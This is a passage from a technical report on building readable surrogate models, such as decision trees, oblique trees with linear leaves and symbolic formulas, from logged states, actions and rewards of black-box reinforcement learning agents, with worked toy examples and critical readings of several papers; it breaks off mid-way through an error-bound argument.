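# White-box surrogates of black-box reinforcement learning agents, learned from logged states, actions and rewards

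## Agents, logs and surrogate models

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring it the most reward. Such agents play games, steer robots and control machinery. Most recent agents store what they have learned in a deep neural network, and nobody can work out their strategy by reading the network's numbers. One way around this is to train a surrogate model, a much simpler model such as a short decision tree (a nested set of if-then questions) or a linear formula. An analyst records the situations the agent met, the actions it took and the rewards it received, then trains the surrogate on these records. If the surrogate behaves enough like the agent, people can read it to understand the agent.

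A black box is a system whose inputs and outputs an observer can record but whose workings are unavailable or unreadable. An agent may be a black box because its owner refuses access, or because no one can understand its internals even when they are open to inspection. In this report, the original agent is the agent under study, and its log is the record of its inputs and outputs.

### The agent and its environment

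Researchers usually describe an agent's situation as a Markov decision process. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) defines this by four parts: a set of states $S$, a set of actions $A$, a reward function $R(s,a)$ that gives a number for taking action $a$ in state $s$, and a transition function $p(s' \mid s,a)$ that gives the probability of each next state $s'$. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the present state and action, not on how the agent got there.

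In a toy example, a robot moves left or right along a corridor of three cells, numbered 1 to 3 from left to right. It can exit by stepping left from cell 1, which earns 2 points, or right from cell 3, which earns 10. Every other step earns nothing. Each episode, or complete run, starts in cell 2 and ends when the robot exits.

A policy $\pi$ is the rule by which the agent picks an action in each state. It can be deterministic, such as "always step right", or stochastic, such as "step right nine times in ten". A stochastic policy assigns each action $a$ a probability $\pi(a \mid s)$ in state $s$.

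The return is the sum of rewards from a given step onward, usually with later rewards discounted:

$$G_t = R_t + \gamma R_{t+1} + \gamma^2 R_{t+2} + \dots$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1, and a smaller $\gamma$ gives distant rewards less weight. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a robot that starts from cell 2 and always steps right earns a return of $0 + 0.9 \times 10 = 9$.

The value $V^{\pi}(s)$ is the return the agent can expect from state $s$ if it follows policy $\pi$. Nothing in the corridor happens by chance, so the values of "always step right" are simply the returns: 8.1 in cell 1, 9 in cell 2 and 10 in cell 3. The action-value $Q^{\pi}(s,a)$ also fixes the first action. It is the expected return from taking $a$ now and following $\pi$ afterwards:

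$$Q^{\pi}(s,a) = R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a)\, V^{\pi}(s')$$

In cell 1, stepping right has an action-value of 8.1 and stepping left has an action-value of 2, so the robot should go right.

With a discount factor of 0.4, the big reward, two steps further off, is worth only $0.4^2 \times 10 = 1.6$ from cell 1, so the nearby exit worth 2 becomes the better choice. In cells 2 and 3 the best action is still to go right. Robots trained well with $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\gamma = 0.4$ therefore follow policies that differ only in cell 1.

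### The log

Bewley and Lawry (2020), in *TRIPLETREE*, describe an outside observer who can record states, actions and rewards but cannot see inside the agent or the environment. The observer collects an ordered set of triplets $(S_t, A_t, R_t)$, one for each time step, and marks where each episode begins and ends. One episode in the corridor gives the triplets (cell 2, right, 0) and (cell 3, right, 10).

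Because the log is in order, the analyst can add up successive rewards to compute the return that followed each recorded state, and compare consecutive states to see how the environment changes. Bewley and Lawry criticise earlier tree surrogates for using only the states and actions and ignoring their order, which leaves many reasonable questions about the agent's performance unanswered.

Even a complete log lacks a discount factor, so whoever computes returns has to choose one (Bewley and Lawry used 0.99 in their first experiment). It also lacks rewards for actions the agent did not take and actions for states it did not visit. For example, the two corridor robots both start in cell 2 and go right, so their logs are identical however long anyone watches. Nobody could tell from those logs that the robots would act differently in cell 1.

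Real logs can contain too few distinct actions to fit some surrogates. *ReShap* (2026) fits trees and regressions to agents that play Atari video games. It gives no logistic regression result for agents trained with A2C, a common algorithm, on MsPacman and RoadRunner, because the recorded play contained fewer than two distinct actions and a classifier needs at least two.

The surrogate also needs states that people can interpret and that are paired with the right actions. Bewley and Lawry assume that each state is a list of numbers with a plain meaning, such as a position or a speed, and they admit that this skips a hard step. An Atari frame is a grid of pixels, and rules about single pixels would mean nothing to a reader, so *Explaining Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents In The Atari Domain* (2021) converts each frame into readable features before training the surrogate. Bain and Sammut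 (2001), in *A Framework for Behavioural Cloning*, describe work that turned recordings of people flying a simulated aircraft into autopilot rules. A pilot reacts to what the instruments showed a second or more earlier, so the experimenters paired each action with an earlier state instead of the current one, and had to guess how much earlier. A software agent usually has no such lag, but it may have received only part of the state or remembered something from before, and then the analyst must also work out what the agent was responding to.

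### What counts as a surrogate

A surrogate, in Saulières's definition, is an interpretable substitute for an agent's opaque policy. *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (2025) puts the usual aim into a formula:

$$\hat{\pi} = \arg\min_{\pi \in \Pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{s^*,a^* \sim \pi^*}\big[\mathcal{L}(s^*, a^*, \pi)\big]$$

Here $\pi^*$ is the original agent's policy, $\Pi$ is the class of models that people can read, such as decision trees up to a certain size, and $\mathcal{L}$ is a penalty for failing to match the agent's action $a^*$ in state $s^*$. The surrogate $\hat{\pi}$ is the readable model with the lowest average penalty over the states the agent visits. Finding it is ordinary supervised learning, with states as inputs and actions as labels, and is called behavioural cloning when the target is a policy. Other surrogates predict rewards or returns instead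 of actions.

*A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Milani, Topin and colleagues, 2022) classifies explanations by when they are produced and how much of the agent's behaviour they cover. By these criteria, a surrogate is post hoc, because the analyst builds it after training to explain an existing model, and global, because it covers the agent's behaviour as a whole. A saliency map is local, because it highlights the parts of one image that affected one decision. A surrogate can also be used to explain single decisions, since a reader can follow one state down the tree to its action, but these explanations are by-products of its description of the whole policy.

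The alternative to a surrogate is to train a readable agent from the start. Milani and colleagues describe CUSTARD, a method that gives the agent extra actions for building a decision tree, so that the finished policy is itself a tree. This rules out any mismatch between model and agent, whereas with a surrogate, they warn, "the explanation is still the approximated model, not the original policy". But the method requires control over the training, so it can't help someone who has to understand an agent that is already running.

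Offline reinforcement learning is easy to confuse with surrogate modelling because both start from logged states, actions and rewards. Offline reinforcement learning seeks a policy with a high return, whereas a surrogate should reproduce the agent's behaviour, including its faults. Suppose a corridor robot steps back from cell 3 to cell 2 one time in five, which only delays the reward. A good surrogate steps back at the same rate, while offline reinforcement learning should remove the habit. Bain and Sammut report a "clean-up effect" in rules learned from flight recordings. The tree-learning program pruned away the pilots' inconsistent and inattentive actions, and the resulting rules flew very smoothly. This made the rules a better autopilot but a less accurate description of the pilots.

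Saulières's survey of more than 250 papers, published up to 2024, places surrogates among several ways of explaining a policy. Some researchers summarise the agent with a few informative clips or states, some redescribe its environment in readable terms, and some build visual tools for inspecting it. The most common approach, with 88 works, is to produce a readable policy. Of these works, 54 train a readable policy directly and 34 build a surrogate, most often a decision tree. More recently, in *Critic-Driven Voronoi-Quantization for Distilling Deep RL Policies to Explainable Models* (2026), Deproost, Steckelmacher and Nowé divide the state space into regions and fit a simple linear model in each. They still list choosing a suitable surrogate among the field's difficulties.

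### Origins

Readable copies of reinforcement learners are older than deep learning. Camacho and Brazdil (2001), in *Improving the Robustness and Encoding Complexity of Behavioural Clones*, report that in 1988 Sammut applied a decision-tree learner to BOXES, a 1968 program that learned to balance a pole on a moving cart. BOXES divided the state space into small boxes and stored one action, left or right, for each. Sammut and Michie (1991), in *Controlling a Black-Box Simulation of a Spacecraft*, give the general form of the rules that the experimenters obtained after pooling many training runs. It has eight if-then lines, which check the pole's angular velocity first and the cart's position last. The rules had the same logical structure as one that another researcher had derived from the equations of motion.

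Behavioural cloning grew out of copying people. Accounts of its history often begin with ALVINN, a neural network that steered a van at Carnegie Mellon University, although the first version did not learn from a driver. In *ALVINN*, Pomerleau trained it in 1988 on 1,200 computer-generated road images, each labelled with the correct turn. Two years later, in *Rapidly Adapting Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation*, he paired live camera images with a human driver's steering and had a working network after about five minutes of driving. In the flight experiments of 1992, three people flew thirty times each, producing a log of about 90,000 events.

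Meanwhile, other researchers were copying models instead of people. *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* (Craven and Shavlik, 1995) presented TREPAN, which builds a decision tree by querying a trained neural network. Model compression, from 2006, used a large model's outputs to train a smaller one. *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) combined compression with imitation learning in VIPER, and extracted decision trees from deep agents that played Pong and balanced a pole. Bastani and his colleagues wanted controllers with properties they could prove, such as never losing a simplified game of Pong. VIPER became a standard way to build surrogates, although explaining the network was not its main purpose.

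### Four levels of access

Which methods an analyst can use depends on what is available besides the log.

An analyst who has only the log can do little more than fit a model to some of the recorded triplets and test it on the rest. Bewley and Lawry's method, TripleTree, uses only the log. The flight experimenters also built their trees from the log alone, but they then tried the trees out in the simulator.

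Relabelling also lets the surrogate's builder query the original agent for the action it would take in states that it did not itself visit. A single query about cell 1 is enough to tell the two corridor robots apart. Relabelling also fixes a weakness of ordinary tree-building, in which each split leaves fewer examples for the splits below it. TREPAN generates new examples and has the network label them, so that every split is based on at least 1,000 examples.

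Some methods also need the agent's action-values or action probabilities. In cell 1, the robot trained with $\gamma = 0.9$ has action-values of 8.1 for right and 2 for left, and the robot trained with $\gamma = 0.4$ has 1.6 and 2. The larger value shows which way each robot goes, and the gap between the values, 6.1 for the first robot and 0.4 for the second, shows how much the choice matters. VIPER uses such gaps to concentrate the tree on states where a mistake would lose a lot of reward. Deproost and colleagues use the agent's critic, the part of its network that estimates value, to decide where to add another region to the surrogate. *So, Tell Me About Your Policy* (2025) trains a linear surrogate using the advantage, which is the action-value minus the value of the state.

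Finally, the analyst may have an environment, usually a simulator, in which to run the surrogate. This is the direct way to measure its reward and find which states its mistakes lead to. Many methods also run the surrogate during training. In DAgger, the procedure behind *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models*, the surrogate acts, the original agent labels the states it reaches, and the analyst retrains the surrogate on the enlarged data. *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* (2025) collects its data the same way. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Physics-Aware Policy Distillation* (2026) goes further and pushes the original agent into near-failure states so that the training data include its recoveries.

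The levels do not form a strict ladder, since DAgger needs an environment but no action-values:

| Method | New answers from the agent | Action-values or probabilities | Running the surrogate in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| TripleTree (Bewley and Lawry) | no | no | no |
| TREPAN (Craven and Shavlik) | yes | no | no |
| DAgger tree (*Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models*) | yes | no | yes |
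| VIPER (Bastani and colleagues) | yes | yes | yes |

"Log only" therefore means the first row, and much of the published work assumes more access than that. The usual terms don't make this clear. A "model-agnostic" method works with any agent architecture, but it may need to query the agent thousands of times. Craven and Shavlik call their network a black box and query it throughout, whereas Bewley and Lawry use the term for something one can only observe. Even Bewley and Lawry could choose how their data were collected, which someone with an old log cannot do. For their first experiment, a vehicle on a straight road, they recorded 10,000 time steps from episodes with random starting points. Random starts in the corridor would soon have put both robots in cell 1.

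## Fitting a readable policy to logged states and actions

To clone an agent's behaviour into a decision tree, analysts usually use CART (classification and regression trees), an algorithm that Leo Breiman and colleagues published in 1984.

### Growing a tree by hand

CART starts with all the rows of the log in one group, the root. It splits this group in two with a test on a single feature, such as whether the distance is at most 3.5, and then splits each new group in the same way. To choose a test, it tries every feature with every threshold halfway between two neighbouring recorded values, and keeps the test that leaves the actions in the new groups least mixed.

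The usual measure of mixing is Gini impurity. If $p_a$ is the share of a group's rows that have action $a$, then

$$I = 1 - \sum_a p_a^2$$

This is the chance that two rows picked at random from the group have different actions, if the same row may come up twice. It is 0 when all the actions are the same, and with two actions it can't exceed 0.5. Suppose a split sends $n_L$ of the group's $n$ rows to the left and $n_R$ to the right. Its score is the drop in impurity, with each new group weighted by its size:

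$$\Delta = I - \frac{n_L}{n} I_L - \frac{n_R}{n} I_R$$

Take a toy car whose log has eight rows and one feature, the distance to a wall, which runs from 1 to 8. The agent brakes at distances 1, 2, 3 and 6 and accelerates at 4, 5, 7 and 8. The root holds four rows of each action, so its impurity is $1 - (0.5^2 + 0.5^2) = 0.5$. There are seven thresholds to try:

| Threshold | Rows to the left | Rows to the right | Weighted impurity | Reduction |
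|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 1 brake | 3 brake, 4 accelerate | 0.429 | 0.071 |
| 2.5 | 2 brake | 2 brake, 4 accelerate | 0.333 | 0.167 |
| 3.5 | 3 brake | 1 brake, 4 accelerate | 0.200 | 0.300 |
| 4.5 | 3 brake, 1 accelerate | 1 brake, 3 accelerate | 0.375 | 0.125 |
| 5.5 | 3 brake, 2 accelerate | 1 brake, 2 accelerate | 0.467 | 0.033 |
| 6.5 | 4 brake, 2 accelerate | 2 accelerate | 0.333 | 0.167 |
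| 7.5 | 4 brake, 3 accelerate | 1 accelerate | 0.429 | 0.071 |

The best split is at 3.5. Its left group has impurity 0, and its right group has impurity $1 - (0.2^2 + 0.8^2) = 0.32$. The weighted average is $\frac{5}{8} \times 0.32 = 0.2$, which is 0.3 lower than the impurity before the split.

If the tree stops here, it has two end groups, or leaves. Each leaf stores its most common action, so the surrogate brakes below 3.5 and accelerates above it. It agrees with the agent on every row except the one at distance 6, or seven of the eight.

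### The lost row

CART could split the right-hand group further. The thresholds 5.5 and 6.5 tie for best, each lowering the group's impurity from 0.32 to 0.267, but neither split alone changes any prediction. For example, a split at 5.5 puts distances 6, 7 and 8 in one leaf with one brake and two accelerates, so the leaf still predicts "accelerate". Distance 6 gets its own leaf only if CART makes both splits. The tree then has four leaves and agrees on all eight rows, but it contains the odd rule "brake between 5.5 and 6.5".

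Whether that rule belongs in the surrogate depends on why the agent braked. The agent may occasionally pick a random action, in which case the row is noise and the extra leaf describes a rule the agent doesn't follow. Or it may always brake at 6, in which case the smaller tree omits a rare but real rule. The agent may also have been responding to something that nobody logged, such as its speed. If it brakes at 6 when moving fast but accelerates when moving slowly, both trees are wrong.

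More rows at distance 6 would narrow this down. If the agent brakes there every time, the rule is probably real. If it brakes only sometimes, the analyst can look for a missing variable. That variable may be speed, which can be calculated from the change in distance between consecutive rows. But if nothing in the log separates the braking rows from the others, the analyst can't tell whether the agent acts at random or responds to something that wasn't logged.

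In practice, analysts handle all such cases with one general rule. They limit the depth of the tree or the number of leaves, require a minimum number of rows in each leaf, or grow the full tree and then prune it. A minimum of two rows per leaf would have ruled out a separate leaf for distance 6, whatever the cause. Without a limit, trees grow large. *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* (2026) allowed up to 1,024 leaves and found that the tree for CartPole, a simple pole-balancing task, grew far larger than the task needs. But the tree for MountainCar stopped growing at 340 leaves or fewer, even with a limit of 2,048.

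Trees grow even larger on harder tasks. *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* (2026) ran CART on 100,000 logged state-action pairs, with 50 features per state. The trees had about 1,800 leaves at a depth of 15 and about 4,200 at a depth of 20, too many to read easily.

### Actions on a scale

Gini impurity treats all differences between actions alike, which is wasteful when some mistakes are much worse than others. Bewley, Lawry and Richards (2020), in *Modelling Agent Policies with Interpretable Imitation Learning*, use a more general measure:

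$$I = \sum_a \sum_{a'} p_a\, p_{a'}\, \ell(a, a')$$

Here $\ell(a,a')$ is the penalty for confusing action $a$ with action $a'$. If every confusion has a penalty of 1, the formula gives Gini impurity. Bewley and his co-authors copied vehicle controllers with five levels of acceleration and set the penalty to the gap between the levels. If the levels are numbered from −2 to 2, a group split evenly between −2 and 2 has an impurity of 2 and a group split evenly between 0 and 1 has an impurity of 0.5, whereas Gini impurity is 0.5 for both.

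When actions are continuous, such as a steering angle or a torque, CART uses the variance of the actions in the group:

$$I = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} (a_i - \bar{a})^2$$

The leaf stores the mean action $\bar{a}$, and everything else works as before. If the toy car's actions are coded as 0 for braking and 1 for accelerating, each group's variance is half its Gini impurity, so the same split is best, with a reduction of 0.15.

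The mean can be a bad summary of the actions in a leaf. For example, an agent might avoid an obstacle by swerving hard left half the time and hard right the other half. If no feature distinguishes the two cases, the leaf stores the average action, which is to drive straight into the obstacle.

Storing one number per leaf also makes smooth control jerky. The tree in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Physics-Aware Policy Distillation* kept a pole balanced for the full 1,000 steps in all 50 test episodes, as the original agent did. But the tree rapidly switched the direction of the force, while the agent made fine adjustments to it. The tree therefore describes the agent's general strategy accurately, but not its manner of control.

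### What each kind of model can express

A tree is only one of the models an analyst can fit to the log, and each makes some policies easy to write down and others hard:

| Model | How it chooses an action | Policies that suit it | Policies that don't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Axis-aligned tree | tests one feature at a time, stores one action per leaf | sharp thresholds, exceptions | diagonal boundaries, smooth control |
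| Oblique tree | tests a weighted sum of features | comparisons such as "distance less than speed" | smooth control |
| Tree with linear leaves | computes a linear formula in each region | smooth control with a few distinct modes | strongly curved responses |
| Boosted ensemble | adds up the outputs of many small trees | almost anything, given enough trees | none in principle, but the sum is hard to follow |
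| Linear or logistic regression | uses one weighted sum everywhere | steady trends | exceptions, changes of mode |
| Symbolic formula | evaluates an equation found by search | policies close to a compact law | long lists of special cases |

If no model in the chosen class can reproduce the original policy exactly, the surrogate is misspecified, and more data won't remove the error.

An axis-aligned tree can only approximate a diagonal boundary with a staircase, and each step requires another split. Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning*, measured the effect of this limitation on eight Atari games. Their method, INTERPRETER, also lets the tree test the difference between two features, such as the player's current position minus its position a moment ago. With 64 nodes, these trees scored at least as well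 as the original agents on six of the games. No axis-aligned tree came close to those scores, even with many nodes. But the number of differences grows with the square of the number of features, and on some games the program ran out of memory until the experimenters removed features that never change.

An analyst who knows which combination of features matters can add it as a new feature. The pole-balancing study added "urgency", the pole's angle plus a multiple of its angular velocity. One ordinary split on urgency gives a diagonal boundary in the plane of the two original features.

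Logistic regression turns a weighted sum of features into a probability for each action. On the toy car's eight rows, the best-fitting curve crosses 50% at a distance of 4.5, so the model brakes at 4 and accelerates at 6, while the agent does the opposite. The model matches the agent on six rows, one fewer than the two-leaf tree. Its advantage is that it shows the probability of accelerating rising gradually, from 40% at distance 4 to 78% at distance 6.

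*Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* includes linear policies among its surrogates because earlier work had shown that they can solve simulated robot tasks. That is a good reason to try them as controllers, but weaker evidence that they will describe a given agent well, since the agent may have learned a nonlinear policy.

Boosting builds an ensemble of small decision trees, fitting each tree to the errors left by the ones before it. Brown and Petrik (2018), in *Interpretable Reinforcement Learning with Ensemble Methods*, trained such ensembles on agents' recorded states and actions, without querying the agents further. On MountainCar, the ensemble earned as much reward as the original agent. On the pole-balancing task, it lasted the full 200 steps in every episode, although the neural network it had learned from sometimes failed.

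Brown and Petrik think the network had overfitted and the trees were less prone to it, but did not test this. A copy that outperforms the original must differ from it somewhere, and that difference matters to anyone who wants to know why the original fails. Brown and Petrik warn that what people learn from the trees may not apply to the agent.

Symbolic regression searches for the form of an equation as well as its constants. *Data-driven Interpretable Hybrid Robot Dynamics* (2025) describes candidates built from operations such as addition, division, logarithms and sines. Since the space of equations is vast, it helps to start from a known law. *What Does Deep Hedging Actually Learn?* (2026) does this for an agent that hedges options, which means holding some of the underlying asset to offset the option's risk. The standard Black–Scholes formula already gives an amount to hold, so the search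 looked only for a correction $g$:

$$\hat{\Delta} = \text{clip}\big(\Delta^{BS} + g(m, \tau, \sigma),\, 0,\, 1\big)$$

Here $m$ describes the current price relative to the option's strike price, $\tau$ is the time left, $\sigma$ is the volatility that option prices imply, and "clip" keeps the result between 0 and 1. The formulas often kept the agent's advantage over Black–Scholes and sometimes increased it, but they did not outperform the neural network in every case.

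### ORCAID: rules for continuous actions

Lopez-Miguel, Eiter and colleagues (2026), in *ORCAID*, combine oblique splits with linear leaves for agents whose actions are continuous. Their method has four steps.

1. It runs the agent, groups the visited states into clusters, and makes new states by adding a little random noise to the cluster centres. It then queries the agent for its action in each new state. The clustering stops the states that the agent visits most often from dominating the fit.
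2. It grows an oblique tree. To score a split, it fits a linear regression on each side and measures the average squared error that remains. Trying every possible weighted sum would take too long, so it starts from random ones and improves the best. It also drops features from the leaf formulas when they make little difference.
3. It merges neighbouring regions when a single formula fits both nearly as well as two did, and simplifies the conditions that define them.
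4. It refines the tree with DAgger, adding only the states where the surrogate and the agent differ widely.

On Mountain Car, where a car has to rock back and forth to get out of a valley, ORCAID produces a policy with only two rules. The force is $0.8x + 0.4$ in one region of the state space and $0.6x - 0.5v - 0.9$ in the other, where $x$ is position and $v$ is velocity, both rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. The first formula is therefore always positive and the second always negative, so the policy pushes the car in opposite directions in the two regions. It earns as much reward as the original agent.

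Lopez-Miguel and colleagues tested ORCAID on nine control tasks against ordinary trees, against RuleFit, which adds simple rules to a single linear model, and against Cubist, which also puts a linear formula in each region but tests one feature at a time. All the methods could query the agent. Each cell below gives the surrogate's reward as a percentage of the agent's, its squared error in thousandths on test data, and its size, which counts the coefficients and conditions in the model:

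| Task | ORCAID | Cubist | Ordinary tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 92%, 24, 59 | 95%, 21, 250 | 93%, 37, 1,625 |
| Inverted double pendulum | 103%, 12, 146 | 69%, 12, 1,595 | 5%, 42, 4,147 |
| Swimmer | 90%, 59, 62 | 101%, 36, 2,761 | 95%, 58, 2,384 |
| Half Cheetah | 78%, 51, 3,215 | 85%, 42, 7,500 | 47%, 72, 6,032 |

ORCAID's models were smaller than Cubist's and the ordinary trees on all nine tasks. Cubist had lower error than ORCAID on seven tasks and tied with it on one, although the paper presents ORCAID as the more accurate method.

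The models differ in size partly because the experimenters let each method's model grow until its test error stopped falling. Their fuller results allow a comparison at similar sizes. On Swimmer, the two methods performed similarly. A Cubist model of about 200 elements earned 95% of the agent's reward with an error of 49, and an ORCAID model of 244 elements earned 93% with an error of 47. On Pendulum, an ORCAID model of 59 elements earned 92%, while a Cubist model of 74 elements earned 78%. Oblique splits therefore help a good deal on some tasks and hardly at all on others.

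The experimenters also removed parts of the method one at a time. Replacing the linear leaves with constant ones cut the reward from 92% to 78% on Pendulum and from 90% to 83% on Swimmer, at the depths they had chosen for these tasks. Without the DAgger step, the reward stayed at 92% on Pendulum but fell to 72% on Swimmer. That version still queried the agent about the noisy states in the first step, so the results don't show how ORCAID would do with only a log.

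An analyst can also use the rules to find flaws in the agent. Swimmer's simulated body is symmetrical, so a rule that works for one bend should also work for its mirror image. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues mirrored the conditions of some rules and made the agent follow the mirrored rules where they applied. Some of these changes raised the agent's reward by a few per cent, which suggests that it had not fully learned the symmetry. This is evidence about the agent as well as the surrogate, because they ran the agent itself with the changed rules.

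### Giving the inputs a meaning

In *Explaining Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents In The Atari Domain*, Sieusahai and Guzdial get readable features for their surrogate by turning each frame into a list of objects. Their program treats the most common colour as the background and joins neighbouring pixels of the same colour into shapes, or sprites. It records each sprite's position and calculates its velocity from the change in position since the previous frame. A decision tree then learns to predict the agent's action from these features.

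On 13 games the tree's accuracy ranged from 74% on Boxing to 99% on Kung Fu Master. The experimenters then made play less predictable with "sticky actions", where the game repeats the previous action a quarter of the time. The agent's input showed its last action, so they also gave the tree that action as a feature. Accuracy still fell on every game except Boxing, and on Seaquest it fell from 93% to 66%.

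Sieusahai and Guzdial prove that the conversion keeps all the information in a frame, but a tree may still be unable to use it. In Boxing, the moving arms constantly change the fighters' outlines, so the program keeps identifying new sprites, and no feature gives the position of one fighter relative to the other. The tree's accuracy on Boxing episodes not used in training was 58%. In Breakout, the ball and paddle have the same colour, so the program records them as a third kind of object when they touch.

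These trees did well with axis-aligned splits, which failed for Kohler and colleagues on Atari. Sieusahai and Guzdial set no limit on tree size and measured agreement, whereas Kohler and colleagues used small trees and measured the game score. Sieusahai and Guzdial's features also included each sprite's velocity, which is the difference between two positions. INTERPRETER needed oblique splits to represent that kind of combination.

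To check whether the agent relied on the same objects as the surrogate, Sieusahai and Guzdial altered the sprites that mattered most to a surrogate made of 100 trees. The agent changed its action in 72% of cases on average, ranging from 41% on Asterix to 95% on Ms Pacman. They give no figure for altering sprites at random, so it's unclear how much of this effect comes from choosing the right sprites rather than from changing the picture at all.

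Another approach is to generate many meaningful features and select among them by fitting a tree, as Bewley and colleagues did in a traffic simulator. They started from eight basic operations, such as "find the next vehicle ahead" and "subtract one speed from another", and combined them up to six deep, which gave 308 candidate features. They then grew a full tree with CART on 125,000 rows and pruned it. The features left in the pruned tree serve as an explanation of what the controller responds to.

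The controllers in this experiment were hand-written, so the experimenters knew exactly what policy the surrogates should copy. One controller was a tree with 39 leaves and six features. Until pruning became heavier, the surrogates came within a quarter of a percentage point of the accuracy of trees that could use only those six features. The other controller adjusted its speed in proportion to an error, which no finite tree can copy exactly, and accuracy levelled off at about 97.5%. The surrogates' small remaining error comes from this misspecification, so a longer log would not remove it.

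Using the wrong features hurt the tree far more. Bewley and colleagues also trained a tree on the distance, direction, speed and heading of nearby vehicles, which are plausible inputs but leave out the junctions. This tree could not reach the same accuracy, and it failed badly when it drove. A tree may therefore fit poorly even if the agent's policy is simple, because the analyst left out information the agent uses. A good fit doesn't prove that the tree uses the same features as the agent, because with 308 overlapping features it can substitute one for another.

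### Agents that choose at random

When an agent's policy is stochastic, the log usually keeps only the action it drew, not the probabilities.

If an agent accelerates with probability 0.6 and brakes with probability 0.4 in some state, a surrogate that always accelerates there will match 60% of the logged actions, and no surrogate can do better. A surrogate that copies the probabilities exactly and samples its actions independently will match only $0.6^2 + 0.4^2 = 52\%$. Measuring agreement with logged actions therefore favours a deterministic surrogate over an exact copy of the agent's policy.

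If the log also holds the probabilities, the surrogate can learn them directly by minimising the cross-entropy, averaged over states:

$$-\sum_a \pi(a \mid s) \log \hat{\pi}(a \mid s)$$

This is smallest when the surrogate's probabilities $\hat{\pi}$ equal the agent's. A single logged action gives the same target on average but is noisy. Estimating the 0.6 from three logged actions gives a standard error of 0.28, and with 100 it is still 0.05. *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* (2024) analyses the same trade-off for models that learn from a teacher model's probabilities, known as soft labels. Soft labels vary less than single answers, but they pass on the teacher's mistakes. This is not a drawback for a surrogate, because it should reproduce the agent's mistakes.

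In *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control*, Dmitruka and Freivalds (2026) report a puzzling result with sampled actions, in which a small decision tree matched the agent more often than a much larger random forest. Their agent relieves overloaded power lines in a simulated grid by switching connections, with 219 actions to choose from. They recorded only states in which at least one line was above 85% of its limit, and for each state they sampled three actions from the agent's probabilities. On this data they trained a tree with 100 leaves and a forest of 100 trees that vote on the action, with about 950 leaves each. The tree picked the agent's most probable action in 78.3% of test states, compared with 63.3% for the forest, which had nearly a thousand times as many nodes.

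Dmitruka and Freivalds suggest that the contradictory labels cause the gap, because the forest may smooth over them while the small tree learns the most common action. Label noise could produce such a gap, but probably because the forest smooths too little. Smoothing should help, since the average of many draws approaches the agent's own probabilities. If the agent picks between two actions with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, the majority of three draws is its top action only 65% of the time, so a leaf that holds a single state, with three draws, will often store the wrong action. A leaf that pools 100 similar states has 300 draws and will almost never store the wrong one. Large trees have more of the tiny leaves, and although a forest averages over its trees, they all learn from the same draws.

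Another possible explanation is that one action dominates the data. In the published drawing of the tree, a single leaf holds 89.6% of the samples and predicts action 147, which reconfigures one substation. If the tree also predicts 147 for 89.6% of the test states, then 147 must be the agent's top action in at least $78.3 - 10.4 = 67.9\%$ of them. A rule that always predicted 147 would then score higher than the forest, and most of the tree's score would come from predicting this one action. However, the drawing shows only the top three levels of an 18-level tree, so this leaf may split further down. The paper doesn't report how often the constant rule would be right.

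The two surrogates also behaved almost identically when they ran the grid. Over 100 new episodes, the tree lasted 472,802 steps and the forest 472,804, and both reached the three-week limit in 59 episodes, against 37 for the agent. Most of their disagreements therefore seem to have made little difference to the grid. Retraining both models on the agent's most probable action, or on its full probabilities, could show whether label noise caused the disagreements. If it did, the forest should catch up. Dmitruka and Freivalds leave this comparison to future work.

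When the inputs were shuffled to see how much each model's chosen actions changed, the agent turned out to depend mostly on how heavily loaded the lines were, and the tree mostly on how the grid was connected. So even where the tree picks the same action as the agent, its rules may not show why the agent chose it.

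## States missing from the log

Most of the agreement figures so far are for states that the original agent visited. When a surrogate acts by itself, its actions determine which states come next, and one wrong action can lead to a state the agent never reached. The log has no data for that state, so the surrogate's next action is little better than a guess. Researchers call this distribution shift, a difference between the states in a model's training data and the states it is used in.

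The problem also affects people who read the surrogate without running it. They often want to know what the agent would do after a fault or a sudden disturbance, but the log may contain no such states. A decision tree still assigns an action to such states, because its splits cover the whole state space, and the printed rules don't show which regions had data.

### How a small error grows

Suppose a toy car on a sloping road drifts 1 centimetre to the right at every step. The agent lets it drift until it is 50 centimetres from the centre of the lane, then steers it back to the centre. Ten such cycles give a log of 510 rows, 500 with the action "straight" (distances 0 to 49) and 10 with "left" (distance 50). An analyst fits a decision tree with at least 25 rows in each leaf. The 10 "left" rows can't be a majority in any leaf, so the tree always goes straight and the car drifts off the road.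 The tree still agrees with the agent on 98% of the logged rows.

In *Sample-based Rule Extraction for Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, Engelhardt, Lange and colleagues trained trees on agents' logged episodes. On two versions of Mountain Car and on pole balancing, CART trees three levels deep achieved about the same return as the agents. On a fourth task, swinging a pendulum up and holding it upright, the agent's average return was −154 and the tree's was −1,241, where 0 is perfect. The agent slowed the pendulum as it neared the top, so its log had no rows in which the pendulum was upright and moving fast. The tree kept swinging the pendulum through those states.

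Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give a limit on the damage, which Ross and Bagnell had proved earlier. Let an episode last $T$ steps, with at most one point to lose at each step, and let $e$ be the surrogate's error rate on the states the agent visits. For a deterministic agent, the argument has three steps:

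1. Along the agent's path, the surrogate disagrees $Te$ times per episode on average, so the chance of at least one disagreement is at most $Te$.
2. Until the first disagreement, the surrogate and the agent pass through the same states, and the surrogate loses nothing.
3. After it, the surrogate may lose every remaining point, which is at most $T$.

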